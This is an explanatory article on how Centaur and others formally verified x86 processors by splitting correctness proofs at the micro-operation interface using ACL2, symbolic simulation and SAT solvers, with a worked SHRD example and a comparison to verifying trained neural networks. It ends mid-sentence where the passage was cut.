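# Dividing a processor correctness proof into automatically checkable lemmas, and whether trained neural networks can be verified the same way

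## What a processor proof has to show, and how a neural network differs

Formally verifying a processor means proving mathematically that its design carries out every machine instruction as the instruction's definition requires. Chip makers also simulate their designs on large numbers of inputs, but simulation reaches only a tiny share of the inputs a processor can meet, while a proof covers them all. A commonly cited example is Intel's Pentium of the 1990s, which divided certain numbers wrongly. *QiMeng-TheoremV* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that only about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers triggered the error. Simulation missed it, and a costly recall followed.

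Engineers now use trained neural networks in cars, medical diagnosis and other areas where errors also have serious consequences. Whether the kind of proof used for processors can work for these networks depends on what that proof consists of.

### Two descriptions of one machine

An instruction set architecture (ISA) defines what each machine instruction does to the state a programmer can see, which consists of the registers (small storage cells inside the processor), the memory, and a pointer to the next instruction. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (Walter, Athanasiou and Manolios, 2025) quotes a textbook definition of the ISA as "anything programmers need to know" to write a working machine-language program. Two chips with the same ISA run the same programs, even if their internal designs differ.

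The microarchitecture is the internal organisation by which one particular processor carries out its ISA. Designers describe it at the register-transfer level (RTL), usually in the language SystemVerilog. This description specifies what every internal register will hold after the next clock tick, and design tools turn it into a circuit. Processors with complicated instruction sets, such as the x86 family found in most PCs, translate each instruction into a sequence of simpler internal operations, called micro-operations or uops, which the circuit then executes.

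Proving anything about an ISA requires a mathematical definition of it. *Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations* (Goel, Slobodova and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard form, which consists of a type that lists everything in the programmer-visible state and a step function that takes a state and returns the state after one instruction. Their x86 step function fetches bytes from memory at the instruction pointer, decodes them into an instruction, computes the results and writes them back. The full definition is long because an x86 instruction can take from 1 to 15 bytes and the model recognises around 3,400 instruction variants.

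Most commercial processors come without such a model, and Walter and colleagues note that the specification is almost always informal. RISC-V, an open instruction set, is an exception. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* that RISC-V's governing body selected an executable model as an official reference in 2020. The model is written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. They compared the RTL of a small Microsoft processor with a Sail specification and found around 30 bugs.

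*Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) gives both an ISA model and an implementation of a toy machine. The machine has one register and three instructions: ADD adds a number to the register, MUL multiplies the register by a number, and CLR sets it to zero. The ISA model is about twenty lines long and finishes one instruction per clock tick. The implementation is about forty lines long and has a pipeline, meaning that it starts the next instruction before finishing the last. A multiplication may occupy it for several ticks. At most moments the implementation therefore holds half-finished work that corresponds to nothing in the ISA model, so simply comparing the two states tick by tick would fail even for a correct design.

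### The condition the proof must establish

The remedy is an abstraction function, a map from the implementation's state to the specification's state. In 1994 Burch and Dill, in *Automatic Verification of Pipelined Microprocessor Control*, proposed one that a computer can work out by itself. Let the pipeline finish everything already in it while no new instruction enters, then discard every part of the state that the programmer cannot see. What remains is an ISA state. The correctness condition then says that two routes from the same starting point must end in the same place:

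```
old design state  ---- step the design ---->  new design state
       |                                             |
    abstract                                      abstract
       v                                             v
 old ISA state    ----- step the ISA ----->    new ISA state
```

Mathematicians call this a commuting diagram. Written as an equation, with A for the abstraction function, it reads

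A(step_design(q, i)) = step_ISA(A(q), i)

for every design state q and every instruction i.

Suppose the toy machine's register holds 5, and an ADD 3 is in the pipeline with its result, 8, computed but not yet stored. The next instruction is ADD 4. On the route along the top and then down, the design takes in ADD 4 and the pipeline drains, leaving 12 in the register. On the route that goes down first, draining the pipeline leaves 8, and the ISA model then executes ADD 4 to get 12. The routes agree only because a wire in the design carries the unstored 8 directly to the next addition. Without that wire, the second ADD would read the old 5 and produce 9, and the diagram would fail.

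Checking one step is enough. If the states match at the start and every step preserves the match, they match after any number of instructions. Two adjustments are common. The ISA model has to stay in the same state on ticks when the design completes no instruction. The condition may also fail for design states that a running machine could never reach, so the proof needs an invariant to exclude them. An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

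Some specifications leave the designer a choice, so requiring the implementation to equal the specification is too strict. The looser requirement is refinement, which means that the specification allows everything the implementation does. The biographical memoir *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994)* (2018) illustrates this with an inverter, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The proof shows that the specification permits every combination of wire values that the circuit permits. The memoir also notes that a short circuit between power and ground permits no consistent values, so it satisfies every specification in this logic, even though a real one would burn.

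The condition also covers only what the abstraction function keeps. Most ISAs hide the cache, a fast store for recently used data. Walter and colleagues discuss Meltdown, an attack that read secret data by timing the cache on processors whose registers and memory behaved as their ISA required.

### Three tools

A theorem prover is a program that checks, and partly finds, proofs in a formal logic. The logic of ACL2, the prover behind the x86 model above, is also a programming language, so a processor model written in it can run test programs, and users can prove theorems about the same model. According to Moore and Heule's *ACL2 Applications, Achievements, Challenges, and Directions*, industrial use of ACL2 began in 1993 with a Motorola signal processor. Provers can handle statements about infinitely many cases, by induction for example, but they have traditionally required months or years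 of expert labour. The labour required is now falling. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a proof of that theorem written by an AI model and checked by the prover Lean. In November Cao and colleagues had AI agents write Lean proofs about hardware, including one that relates PicoRV32, a small RISC-V core, to the official Sail model.

Symbolic simulation means running a design on variables instead of concrete values. Each bit of the result is then a formula in those variables, and together the formulas describe the result for all inputs. Swords and Davis (2011), in *Bit-Blasting ACL2 Theorems*, give the example of a number whose bits are 0, A∧B, 0 and 1, so its value is 5 if A and B are both true and 1 otherwise. Adding 1 gives new formulas that represent 6 or 2. They applied the method to a well-known short but hard-to-follow piece of code that counts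 the 1s in a 32-bit number. The proof took 0.09 seconds, while trying all 2³² inputs took 143 seconds. The proof for the 128-bit version, which has too many inputs to try, took 0.58 seconds. Their first attempt mistakenly used a multiplication of the wrong width. It gave correct answers on the inputs 0, 1, 7 and 23, but the tool produced three inputs on which it failed.

What symbolic simulation leaves behind is often a large Boolean formula, and a SAT solver takes over from there. It finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, offer a small example:

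(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

Setting x₁ and x₂ to true and x₃ to false satisfies all four brackets. A solver guesses a value for one variable, fills in whatever that guess forces, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also record the reason for each contradiction to avoid repeating it. To prove that a circuit matches its specification, engineers build a formula that is true exactly when the outputs of the two differ. If no values satisfy the formula, the circuit and specification agree on every input. Any values that do satisfy it are a concrete failing case. In bounded model checking, the formula describes every behaviour of a design up to a fixed number of steps, and the solver searches those behaviours for a violation. SAT is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every formula would also quickly solve a whole class of notoriously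 hard problems. Solvers can still handle very large formulas from industry, but they sometimes run out of time, which is one reason to divide a proof into pieces.

### Why dividing the proof helps

A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps the lowest eight bits of the sum performs addition modulo 256. Each input has 256 possible values, so checking the circuit as a whole means testing 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs. But a designer could build it from two copies of a 4-bit adder. The lower copy adds the lower halves of the two numbers and passes a carry to the upper copy, as in addition on paper.

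One lemma describes the 4-bit adder. For inputs a and b between 0 and 15 and a carry-in c of 0 or 1, the four sum bits s and the carry-out d satisfy

16d + s = a + b + c.

There are 16 × 16 × 2 = 512 cases. The same lemma serves both copies. For 200 + 106 it gives:

| | Upper half | Lower half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1100 (12) | 1000 (8) |
| 106 | 0110 (6) | 1010 (10) |
| Carry in | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 19 = 16 + 3 | 18 = 16 + 2 |
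| Sum bits | 0011 (3) | 0010 (2) |
| Carry out | 1, dropped | 1, passed to the upper half |

The circuit's output is 3 × 16 + 2 = 50, which equals 306 − 256. The general argument multiplies the upper half's equation by 16 and adds the lower half's. The carry between the halves appears once on each side and cancels, so the eight output bits equal the true sum, apart from a possible 256. A solver or enumeration checks the 512 cases, and a theorem prover checks the algebra.

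An adder this small doesn't need to be divided, because a computer can check all 65,536 cases in an instant. But a 64-bit adder has 2¹²⁸ input pairs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If it is built as a chain of sixteen 4-bit adders, its proof still relies on the same 512 cases. This division depends on someone knowing what the wire between the halves means. A lemma that left out the carry-in would have only 256 cases but would be useless for the upper half. The boundaries in a processor are harder to describe, but designers have usually described some of them already. For example, engineers at the chip designer Centaur Technology divided their x86 proof at the uops.

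### What a trained network is

A neural network is a function from a list of numbers to a list of numbers, computed in layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table A of numbers called weights, adds another list b, and applies a simple function to every entry, often ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is as definite a mathematical object as an adder.

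In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives a tiny network that computes the larger of two numbers. Its first layer produces ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and the second adds the first two values and subtracts the third. For the input (3, 2), the first layer gives 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3. A little algebra shows that the output is correct for every pair. Bollig then keeps the structure but changes the weights to numbers like 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, which are much more like the weights that training produces. The new network appears to compute the maximum slightly inaccurately, returning 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93).

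To prove something about such a network, one usually states a property of the form

for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)),

where f is the network, P says which inputs matter and Q says what the output must satisfy, sometimes by comparison with x. Here P might say that both inputs lie between 0 and 100, and Q that the output is within 1 of the larger. The three examples all pass. The property is false all the same: for (100, 0) the weights give 107.9. Programs exist that search for such counterexamples, or prove there are none, much as SAT solvers do for circuits.

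The same logical form therefore applies to networks, and a network can fail a property as clearly as an adder can. The difficulty is finding P and Q. The maximum already had a mathematical definition, but people mostly train networks for tasks that have none, such as telling dogs from cats in photographs. Bollig observes that it is extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. One can still state narrower properties, for example that small changes to a given picture do not change the label, but a network may satisfy that property and still label the picture wrongly every time.

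A processor's designers build to a written ISA. When Cao and colleagues found that PicoRV32 handled one instruction, FENCE, differently from the RISC-V specification, the processor was at fault because the specification defines correct behavior. A neural network is instead trained on examples, which establish what it should do only on the inputs somebody collected. No document specifies what it should do on all other inputs. No designer decided what the numbers passing between two layers represent either, whereas the designer of an adder decides which wire holds the carry. A proof about a trained network therefore needs a substitute for the ISA, and it is an open question whether the network, its task or the system around it can supply one.

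## Dividing the proof at the processor's internal instruction set

The uops of an x86 processor form an internal instruction set, and Centaur's engineers used it to divide their proof in two. They proved that the execution hardware carries out each uop according to its written definition. Separately, they proved that the uops issued for an x86 instruction together produce the result the ISA requires. The second proof uses only the uop definitions, so it doesn't need to include how the hardware adds or multiplies.

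The proof Goel and colleagues describe covers four blocks of the chip. DECODE turns a string of bytes into an instruction with fields for the operation and its operands. XLATE translates that instruction into uops. For a simple instruction, it looks up a fixed sequence in a table. For a complicated one, it issues a few opening uops, called the prelude, and then an address in the microcode ROM, a read-only memory on the chip that holds longer uop programs. UCODE steps through these programs, which can branch and loop. EXEC contains the units that do arithmetic and logic. The proof leaves out the memory system and the scheduler, which decides when each uop runs.

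### The two models

The step function of the x86 model has four parts:

```
bytes     = fetch(instruction pointer, memory)
instr     = decode_ISA(bytes, configuration)
results   = exec_ISA(instr, state)
new state = update(results, state)
```

The configuration is a set of registers that control the processor's mode of operation. Decoding depends on it because an instruction can be legal in one mode and illegal in another. Decoding and execution can also return an exception, the processor's signal that it can't carry out the instruction normally. The outline above omits exceptions.

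ACL2 programs generate much of the decoding function from a single list of instructions. They also use the list to generate theorems for checking Centaur's hardware. Goel and Sumners (2019), in *Using x86isa for Microcode Verification*, built the first version of this list from the instruction descriptions in Intel's manuals. The entry for the vector instruction VPMULLQ, for example, contains its opcode, the processor features it needs, the sources of its three operands, the function that computes its result, and its exceptions. To support decoding a new instruction, an engineer only has to add an entry.

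The microcode model has a similar step function, but one step executes one uop:

```
uop       = get_uop(counter, configuration)
data      = fetch_data(uop, state)
results   = exec_uop(uop, data, configuration)
counter   = next_address(counter, results)
new state = update(results, counter, state)
```

Its state includes internal registers as well as those a programmer can see. The counter tracks which prelude uops are still to run and the position in the ROM. A single x86 instruction may take many steps, and a special address marks the end.

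Both halves of the proof use `exec_uop`, which defines what each uop does to its data. For example, the definition of the uop AND truncates both operands to the source size, combines them bit by bit and truncates the result to the destination size. With a source size of 8 bits and a destination size of 64, the operands 300 and 271 become 44 and 15, and the result is 12. Without truncating the operands, the result would be 268. The definition must specify such details, but it leaves out gates, clock cycles and where the operands came from.

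Once the engineers have checked the hardware against this definition, every proof about an x86 instruction that uses AND can use the definition. They proved about 600 uops correct for one processor. Without this division, the proof for each of the 3,400 instruction variants would have to simulate the EXEC hardware again for every uop in its sequence.

In *Microcode Verification* (2014), Davis, Slobodova and Swords had already used the same uop definitions for hardware and microcode proofs. They point out that earlier machine-code and microcode proofs relied on machine models that nobody had verified against the hardware. Using a definition in both kinds of proof also helps expose mistakes in it. If the definition of AND differed from the hardware, the hardware proof would fail. If the definition and the hardware were wrong in the same way, the proof of an x86 instruction that depends on AND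 would normally fail, because the ISA would require a different result.

### The three theorems and how they combine

The circuit represents an instruction as signals on wires, while the models use structured data, so the proof needs small functions to convert between them. Let `decode_RTL` stand for the whole process of placing the arguments on DECODE's input wires, running the block and reading the answer from its output wires. Let `exec_RTL` stand for the same process with EXEC. Finally, let `run_uops` be the function that passes an instruction to XLATE, runs the microcode model until it reaches the end address, and reads out the results. The three theorems are then:

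```
Decode correctness:
    decode_RTL(bytes, cfg)    = decode_ISA(bytes, cfg)

Translate/microcode correctness:
    run_uops(instr, state)    = exec_ISA(instr, state)

Execution correctness:
    exec_RTL(uop, data, cfg)  = exec_uop(uop, data, cfg)
```

Each equation must hold for all values of its variables. Decode correctness means that the hardware extracts the same instruction from the bytes as the ISA model does, or raises the same exception. Translate/microcode correctness means that running the uops to completion has the same effect as the x86 instruction. Execution correctness means that the hardware computes what the uop's definition requires.

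The aim is a theorem about the four blocks working together. Let `run_uops_RTL` be the same as `run_uops`, except that it executes each uop with the real hardware, `exec_RTL`, instead of the definition, `exec_uop`. The processor's treatment of a string of bytes is then the first line below, and three substitutions turn it into the ISA's:

```
  run_uops_RTL(decode_RTL(bytes, cfg), state)
= run_uops_RTL(decode_ISA(bytes, cfg), state)    by decode correctness
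= run_uops(decode_ISA(bytes, cfg), state)        by execution correctness
= exec_ISA(decode_ISA(bytes, cfg), state)        by translate/microcode correctness
```

The substitution in the middle applies execution correctness once for every uop. The hardware and the definition give the same results for a uop, so both versions of the model move to the same next state and the same next uop. The argument repeats until the program ends.

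Goel and colleagues call the combined statement single-instruction correctness. It covers what the processor does after fetching the bytes and before writing the results back to the programmer-visible state. It holds only for instructions whose lemmas the team has proved, and in 2020 these were a small subset of the 3,400 variants.

Centaur's proof starts from what Goel and Sumners call a "clean" state, in which no other instruction interferes. This is simpler than the starting state in Burch and Dill's diagram, where the pipeline may hold partly executed instructions. Starting from a clean state makes the whole execution, which takes many clock cycles, a single function from an initial state to a final one. Engineers then have to find far fewer invariants, and interactions between overlapping instructions are left to a separate proof.

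The substitutions are simple, but only if the lemmas fit together exactly, and an engineer who joins correct lemmas by hand can still make a mistake. Centaur stated all of its lemmas in ACL2, so the same prover can check both the lemmas and how they combine. In *A Flexible Formal Verification Framework for Industrial Scale Validation*, Slobodová, Davis and colleagues (2011) considered the joining of lemmas the weak point of earlier multiplier proofs at Intel and IBM. Intel's theorem prover was only loosely connected to its symbolic simulator, and they knew of no theorem prover used in IBM's proofs.

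### Turning SystemVerilog into functions

A theorem about `exec_RTL` is useful only if that function matches the circuit. *Building Blocks for RTL Verification in ACL2* (Swords, 2018) reports that for Centaur's first proof, of a microcode division routine, engineers copied the code into ACL2 by hand. That was manageable for one routine, but copying a whole execution unit would take too long, and the copy would be out of date after the next design change. The team therefore wrote tools to generate the functions from the SystemVerilog files.

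Swords demonstrates the tools on a small circuit that counts the 1s in a 32-bit number. The circuit adds neighbouring bits, then neighbouring two-bit totals, and so on, taking five clock cycles.

A parser called VL reads the SystemVerilog design and produces a tree of its parts. VL is a large program because the SystemVerilog standard is 1,275 pages long. A second tool translates the tree into SV, a much simpler language in which a module consists only of wires and the expressions assigned to them. A compiler then merges the modules and combines the assignments into one formula for each register's next value.

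At this point the circuit is a finite state machine, which still works one clock tick at a time. To turn it into an ordinary function, the engineer specifies which inputs to supply at which tick and when to read the output. The tool then substitutes the formulas for one tick into those for the next. For example, if a register r receives a + b at one tick and the output receives r × c at the next, the substitution gives (a + b) × c, which no longer refers to clock ticks. For the bit counter, the result is a formula for the count in terms of the input number. It returns 11 for the hexadecimal number 38F0A500, and one can state a theorem that it returns the right count for every input.

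These formulas can be very long. ACL2's *Stvs-and-testing* tutorial works through a run of a small arithmetic unit that receives two numbers at one tick and the operation to perform at the next. Simplification reduces the run's output formula from around 11,000 lines to about two screens. Centaur's engineers defined runs for decoding one instruction and for executing one uop, which gave them the functions in the three theorems.

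The proof still depends on the conversion being correct. ACL2's documentation page *Sv* describes an exact mathematical meaning for the expressions and simplification methods that provably preserve it. But in 2018 Swords called SV as a whole "almost-formal" and hoped it was simple enough to have a formal semantics someday. If the tools translate a SystemVerilog construct incorrectly, the theorem would be about a slightly different circuit from the one Centaur makes. The proof would not reveal this error, but tests that compare the model with an ordinary simulator could.

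### Blocks without a specification

DECODE and EXEC each have a specification of their own, but XLATE and UCODE do not. Where the microcode model needs to know which uop comes next, it runs the functions extracted from these two blocks. The model is therefore a mixture:

| Part of a microcode step | Source of its definition | Relation to the RTL |
|---|---|---|
| Get the uop | RTL of XLATE and UCODE | Extracted from it |
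| Fetch its data | Engineers | Assumed to match |
| Execute it | Engineers | Proved to match, except for loads and stores |
| Find the next address | RTL of UCODE | Extracted from it |
| Update the state | Engineers | Assumed to match |

Using part of the design in the model that helps to verify it doesn't make the proof circular, because the extracted functions are all on the implementation side of the equation, inside `run_uops`, and the other side contains only the ISA. Suppose XLATE wrongly translated an instruction to add 5 and 3 into a subtraction uop. The model would run that uop and return 2, while the ISA requires 8, so the proof would fail. The engineers can therefore find out that XLATE issued the wrong uops without writing down which ones it should issue.

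In *Robustness of formal verification of x86 microprocessors*, Slobodova, Swords and colleagues (2021) call this an implicit specification. They considered writing an explicit specification for the decoding, translation and control hardware, but concluded that it would be as complex as the design, keep changing and be "unmaintainable". A table that maps instructions to uops has no obvious shorter description.

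In EXEC, by contrast, the hardware for a 512-bit multiplication is large and takes a lot of computation to simulate, but the engineers can describe what it computes in a few lines. An explicit specification is worth the effort here because it replaces the complicated hardware in every later proof. Goel and Sumners obtained the uop specifications by talking to the logic designers.

The most immediate drawback of leaving XLATE and UCODE unspecified is that the symbolic simulation has to pass through their RTL, and its formulas can become too large to handle. If the next uop isn't fixed, the simulator has to carry every possibility forward, and the possibilities multiply at each step. Goel and colleagues therefore restrict the instruction enough that XLATE always produces the same sequence of uops, although the data can still vary. Before attempting the main proof, their tools check that the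 restrictions allow this sequence and no other.

Without a specification of the translator, XLATE, the engineers also can't prove once that it handles every instruction correctly. They know it handles an instruction correctly only after completing the proof for that instruction. A failed proof is also harder to diagnose, because the wrong result could come from the translation, the sequencer or the microcode. Since the proof compares only final results, a needlessly slow sequence of uops would pass.

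### Keeping the proofs valid as the design changes

Centaur accepted these costs largely because its designs changed constantly. Its verification engineers started work early in each project, when the design was still incomplete, and according to Slobodova and colleagues, the proofs had to last for months or even years. Davis and colleagues explain that microcode keeps changing even after the hardware design is frozen, because a microcode patch is by then the preferred way to fix a bug.

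An automatically extracted model can keep up with this. By 2011 the tools could translate an entire Centaur processor, about 600,000 lines of Verilog, in around twenty minutes, so the engineers could rebuild the model and rerun many of the proofs every night. They ran slow proofs, such as those for 64-bit multiplication, weekly. Davis and colleagues also modified the assembler, which converts microcode into the contents of the ROM, to produce a listing for ACL2, so that the model always contained the same microcode as the chip.

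Goel and colleagues report that their proofs usually need no intervention after everyday changes. If a designer moves a routine to another ROM address, or a programmer uses different internal registers, the rebuilt model includes the change, and the theorem is still that the final result matches the ISA. A new storage format for the ROM doesn't affect the proofs either, because the model reads the ROM with the hardware's own logic. A written specification of the translator would need updating in many of these cases, even when the processor remained correct.

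Other changes do break proofs, and an engineer then has to find out why. Slobodova and colleagues list the possible causes. An EXEC proof may fail because of a bug, an intended design change or a new definition of a uop. A microcode proof may fail because the decoder, translator or sequencer has a bug, because a uop's definition has changed in a way that affects the microcode, or because the proof needs adjusting even though the microcode is correct. The microcode proofs depend on the uop definitions, so changing a definition to suit EXEC can't invalidate them unnoticed.

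The choice of block also affects how hard the proofs are to maintain. Centaur initially proved theorems about small units inside EXEC, such as the floating-point adder, but designers often changed these units' connections and timing. The team later stated its theorems about EXEC as a whole, whose interface changed less often. Proofs about the larger block also required fewer assumptions about inputs, because the model now included the hardware that produced signals the small units had received from outside.

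### What makes a good dividing point

Centaur's experience suggests dividing a proof at a stable interface where an engineer can describe what passes through and the lemmas on either side are small enough for a solver to check.

The uops meet the first two requirements well. Designers need a fixed format for uops so that the scheduler can send each one to the right unit, and most uops have a familiar meaning, such as adding two integers. The list of uops changes from one project to the next, but a new uop mainly requires a new definition and a new execution lemma.

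However, the requirements can conflict. Moving from a small unit to the whole of EXEC made the interface more stable but meant the tools had to process far more hardware. This was practical for Centaur because its symbolic simulator and the available SAT solvers had improved. Proof time can still rise sharply as a circuit grows. With the default method, Swords proved the bit counter correct for 128 bits in 2 seconds and for 512 bits in 95 seconds, but gave up on 1,024 bits after ten minutes. A specification that added up the bits in the same order as the circuit reduced the time to 2.7 seconds.

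Long microcode programs may need to be divided further. Davis and colleagues verified a 54-instruction division routine in 11 pieces, five of which described short blocks of code while most of the others joined blocks together. Each piece needs a precondition, a statement of what must be true when its code starts running. When several instructions share a routine, Goel and colleagues usually repeat the automatic proof for each instruction instead of proving the routine once, because the routine's precondition may change whenever the design does. They generally divide the microcode only when a routine already needs an engineer to guide the theorem prover.

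## Proving one x86 instruction correct, step by step

The x86 instruction SHRD, short for "shift right double", shifts one register to the right and fills the empty positions at the top with the lowest bits of another. Programs use it to work on long strings of bits, and Intel's processors have supported it since the 80386. Goel and colleagues use it to show how Centaur proved a whole instruction correct, from its bytes to its result. Their version shifts a 64-bit register by an amount that is part of the instruction:

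```
SHRD RCX, RDX, imm8        bytes: 48 0F AC D1 imm8
```

RCX is the destination, RDX is the source, and imm8 is a byte that holds the shift amount. Suppose RCX holds 0123456789ABCDEF in hexadecimal, the lowest 16 bits of RDX are 7788, and the shift amount is 16. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four bits, so the shift pushes the last four digits of RCX, CDEF, out on the right, and 7788 comes in on the left. RCX should end up holding 77880123456789AB.

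### The instruction as uops

DECODE first splits up the bytes. The byte 48 is a prefix that selects 64-bit operands, and 0F AC is the opcode. D1 is 11 010 001 in binary, where 11 means the destination is a register rather than memory, 010 identifies RDX, and 001 identifies RCX. XLATE then issues two prelude uops and the address of a routine in the microcode ROM. The table lists the program on one of Centaur's designs, without the uops that only compute flags (single bits that record, for example, whether a result is zero). Registers whose names start with G are internal, so programmers can't see them.

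| Uop | Effect | Value in this run |
|---|---|---|
| MOVSX G2, RCX | Copy the destination | 0123456789ABCDEF |
| MOVZX G3, imm8 | Copy the shift amount | 16 |
| AND G3, G3, 63 | Keep its lowest six bits | 16 |
| MOV G10, −1 | Fill G10 with 1s | FFFFFFFFFFFFFFFF |
| JE G3, 0 | Jump to another routine if the shift amount is 0 | No jump |
| SUB G5, 0, G3 | Negate the shift amount | FFFFFFF0 |
| SHR_ZF G10, G10, G5 | Shift G10 right by the lowest six bits of G5, unless the subtraction gave 0 | FFFF |
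| AND_ZF G10, G10, 0 | Clear G10 if the subtraction gave 0 | FFFF |
| AND G6, RDX, G10 | Keep the bits of RDX that G10 selects | 7788 |
| SHR G7, G2, G3 | Shift right | 00000123456789AB |
| SHL G2, G7, G3 | Shift back left | 0123456789AB0000 |
| OR G2, G2, G6 | Put the source bits in the gap | 0123456789AB7788 |
| ROR G7, G2, G3 | Rotate right | 77880123456789AB |
| OR RCX, G7, G7 | Copy the result to RCX | 77880123456789AB |

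The routine uses a mask of sixteen 1s to select the bits it needs from RDX. It makes the mask by shifting sixty-four 1s right by 48 places. It gets 48 by negating the shift amount, 16, and using the lowest six bits of the result, which are 110000 in binary. The rotation near the end shifts bits right and brings those that leave on the right back in on the left.

Few software programmers would write the routine this way. The last uop, for instance, copies a register by combining it with itself. Goel and colleagues explain that microcode programmers choose uops that finish quickly or give the scheduler more freedom to reorder. The programmers also reuse existing uops in inventive ways, because adding a new one to the hardware is difficult. The resulting code is hard to check by reading.

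### The same run with variables

The concrete run tests one combination of inputs. The two registers and the shift byte have 136 bits between them, so there are 2¹³⁶ combinations, or about 9 × 10⁴⁰. To cover them all, let c be the value in RCX, d the value in RDX, and n the lowest six bits of the shift byte. If n is between 1 and 63, the uops produce

```
G10 = 2^n − 1
G6  = d mod 2^n
G7  = floor(c / 2^n)
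G2  = 2^n · floor(c / 2^n) + (d mod 2^n)
RCX = floor(c / 2^n) + 2^(64−n) · (d mod 2^n)
```

The last line is the result the ISA requires, c shifted right by n places with the lowest n bits of d filling the top n places. If n is 0, the program jumps at JE, and RCX must keep its old value.

Somebody had to work out this algebra, and Centaur wanted proofs that didn't depend on such insight, so its tools work on individual bits. For example, the top bit of the result is the top bit of c if n is 0, and bit n−1 of d otherwise. This can be written as a formula that uses the six bits of n to select one of 64 input bits. The tools derive one formula for the top bit by simulating the uops and another by simulating the ISA's definition of SHRD, then check that the two always agree. They do the same for the other 63 bits and the flags.

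### How GL proves a finite theorem

GL, a tool Swords and Davis built into ACL2, does this. It proves theorems that exhaustive testing could settle in principle. The user supplies a hypothesis, a conclusion, and a list of Boolean variables for the bits of each input. GL then evaluates the conclusion on these variables to get a single Boolean formula. The theorem holds if that formula can never be false.

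GL tracks how values depend on each other. In one of Swords and Davis's examples, a number q is 6 if A and B are both true and 2 otherwise, while r is 5 if A is true and 4 otherwise. If q and r were independent, their sum could be 6, 7, 10 or 11. GL's formula for q + r excludes 10, because q is 6 only when A is true, and r is then 5.

When a program branches on a condition that involves variables, GL evaluates both branches and joins the results with an if-then-else. Some other simulators follow each branch as a separate path, which can take a lot of computation. Ueyama and Shinagawa (2026), in *sail-x86*, give the example of an instruction that counts the 1s in a 64-bit register. If it is defined as a loop that tests one bit at a time, the number of paths doubles 64 times. They replaced many such branches in their x86 model with bit operations and used a solver to prove that each replacement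 computes the same result. Their simulator could then finish 92% of 6,192 blocks of handwritten assembly code within a minute, up from 76%.

GL also has to prove that the Boolean variables can represent every input the hypothesis allows. Suppose the theorem covers all whole numbers from 0 to 2³² − 1 and the user supplies 32 variables. GL uses one bit for the sign, so those variables only reach 2³¹ − 1. The simulation succeeds, but GL rejects the theorem because half the inputs are missing. The hypothesis can also reduce the computation the simulation needs. *Centaur Verification Approach* (Davis, Hunt and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which the hypothesis requires one input to be even and another to be odd, so GL fixes their lowest bits at 0 and 1 before the simulation starts.

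GL can store formulas in two ways. One is a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests the variables in a fixed order until it reaches "true" or "false", with identical parts merged. For a given order, formulas with the same meaning have the same diagram, so comparing two of them is immediate. Most of the computation goes into building the diagrams, and the amount depends on the order. For example, a diagram that tests whether two 64-bit numbers are equal stays small if it alternates between their bits, because it only has to track whether all the pairs so far have matched. If it reads all of one number first, it needs a separate branch for each of that number's 2⁶⁴ possible values.

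The alternative to a BDD is a graph of AND and NOT operations. It takes little computation to build and needs no variable order, but two different graphs can represent the same function, so a SAT solver has to show that their outputs never differ. According to Swords and Davis, BDDs often do better when an operation combines two numbers in a regular way, while SAT often does better when no good variable order is apparent. For many of Centaur's proofs, SAT worked well enough that they never looked for an order.

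ACL2 has verified GL's code, including its BDD operations, but the SAT solver is an outside program that might contain bugs. If the solver finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running it. If the solver reports that none exists, it can record a proof made of small steps. For example, it may conclude "y or z" from "x or y" and "not x or z", and it continues until it reaches a contradiction. Matt Kaufmann, one of ACL2's developers, wrote a program to check these steps and proved in ACL2 that the program is correct. For a collection of theorems about one of Centaur's arithmetic units, the proofs took 10 minutes without recording. With recording, solving took 25 minutes and checking took another 6. Goel and colleagues still had their solver proofs checked in 2019.

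### Keeping the lemmas small

A single lemma about DECODE would have to cover every string of up to 15 bytes in every processor mode. Centaur's tools split it into a few thousand lemmas, by opcode (about a thousand are legal) and by a few of the block's internal settings. Each lemma takes 5 to 10 seconds. At ten seconds each, 3,000 lemmas would take more than eight hours on one computer, but the lemmas don't depend on each other, so many machines can share the work.

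SHRD's entry in the ISA model's instruction list includes one exception for the LOCK prefix, which reserves memory during an instruction, and another for an invalid memory address. Only the LOCK exception can occur during decoding, so the decode lemma checks that DECODE raises it exactly when it should. Other lemmas check that bytes matching no entry in the list cause an illegal-instruction exception.

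The microcode lemma needs a legal instruction to start from. DECODE passes instructions to XLATE as a structure with many fields. To verify SHRD with RCX and RDX, an engineer specifies only the name, the opcode, the operand size, the processor mode and the two registers, and marks the shift amount as a variable. The tools then run the solver on the claim that DECODE raises an exception for every instruction that fits this description, which should be false. If the solver proves the claim, the engineer's choices probably contradict each other. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, which is a legal instruction with every field filled in. The counterexample can't have a LOCK prefix, for example, since SHRD with LOCK is illegal. The tools turn the shift amount back into a variable and keep the other fields as they are. This usually takes about ten seconds, even for instructions with complicated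 encodings.

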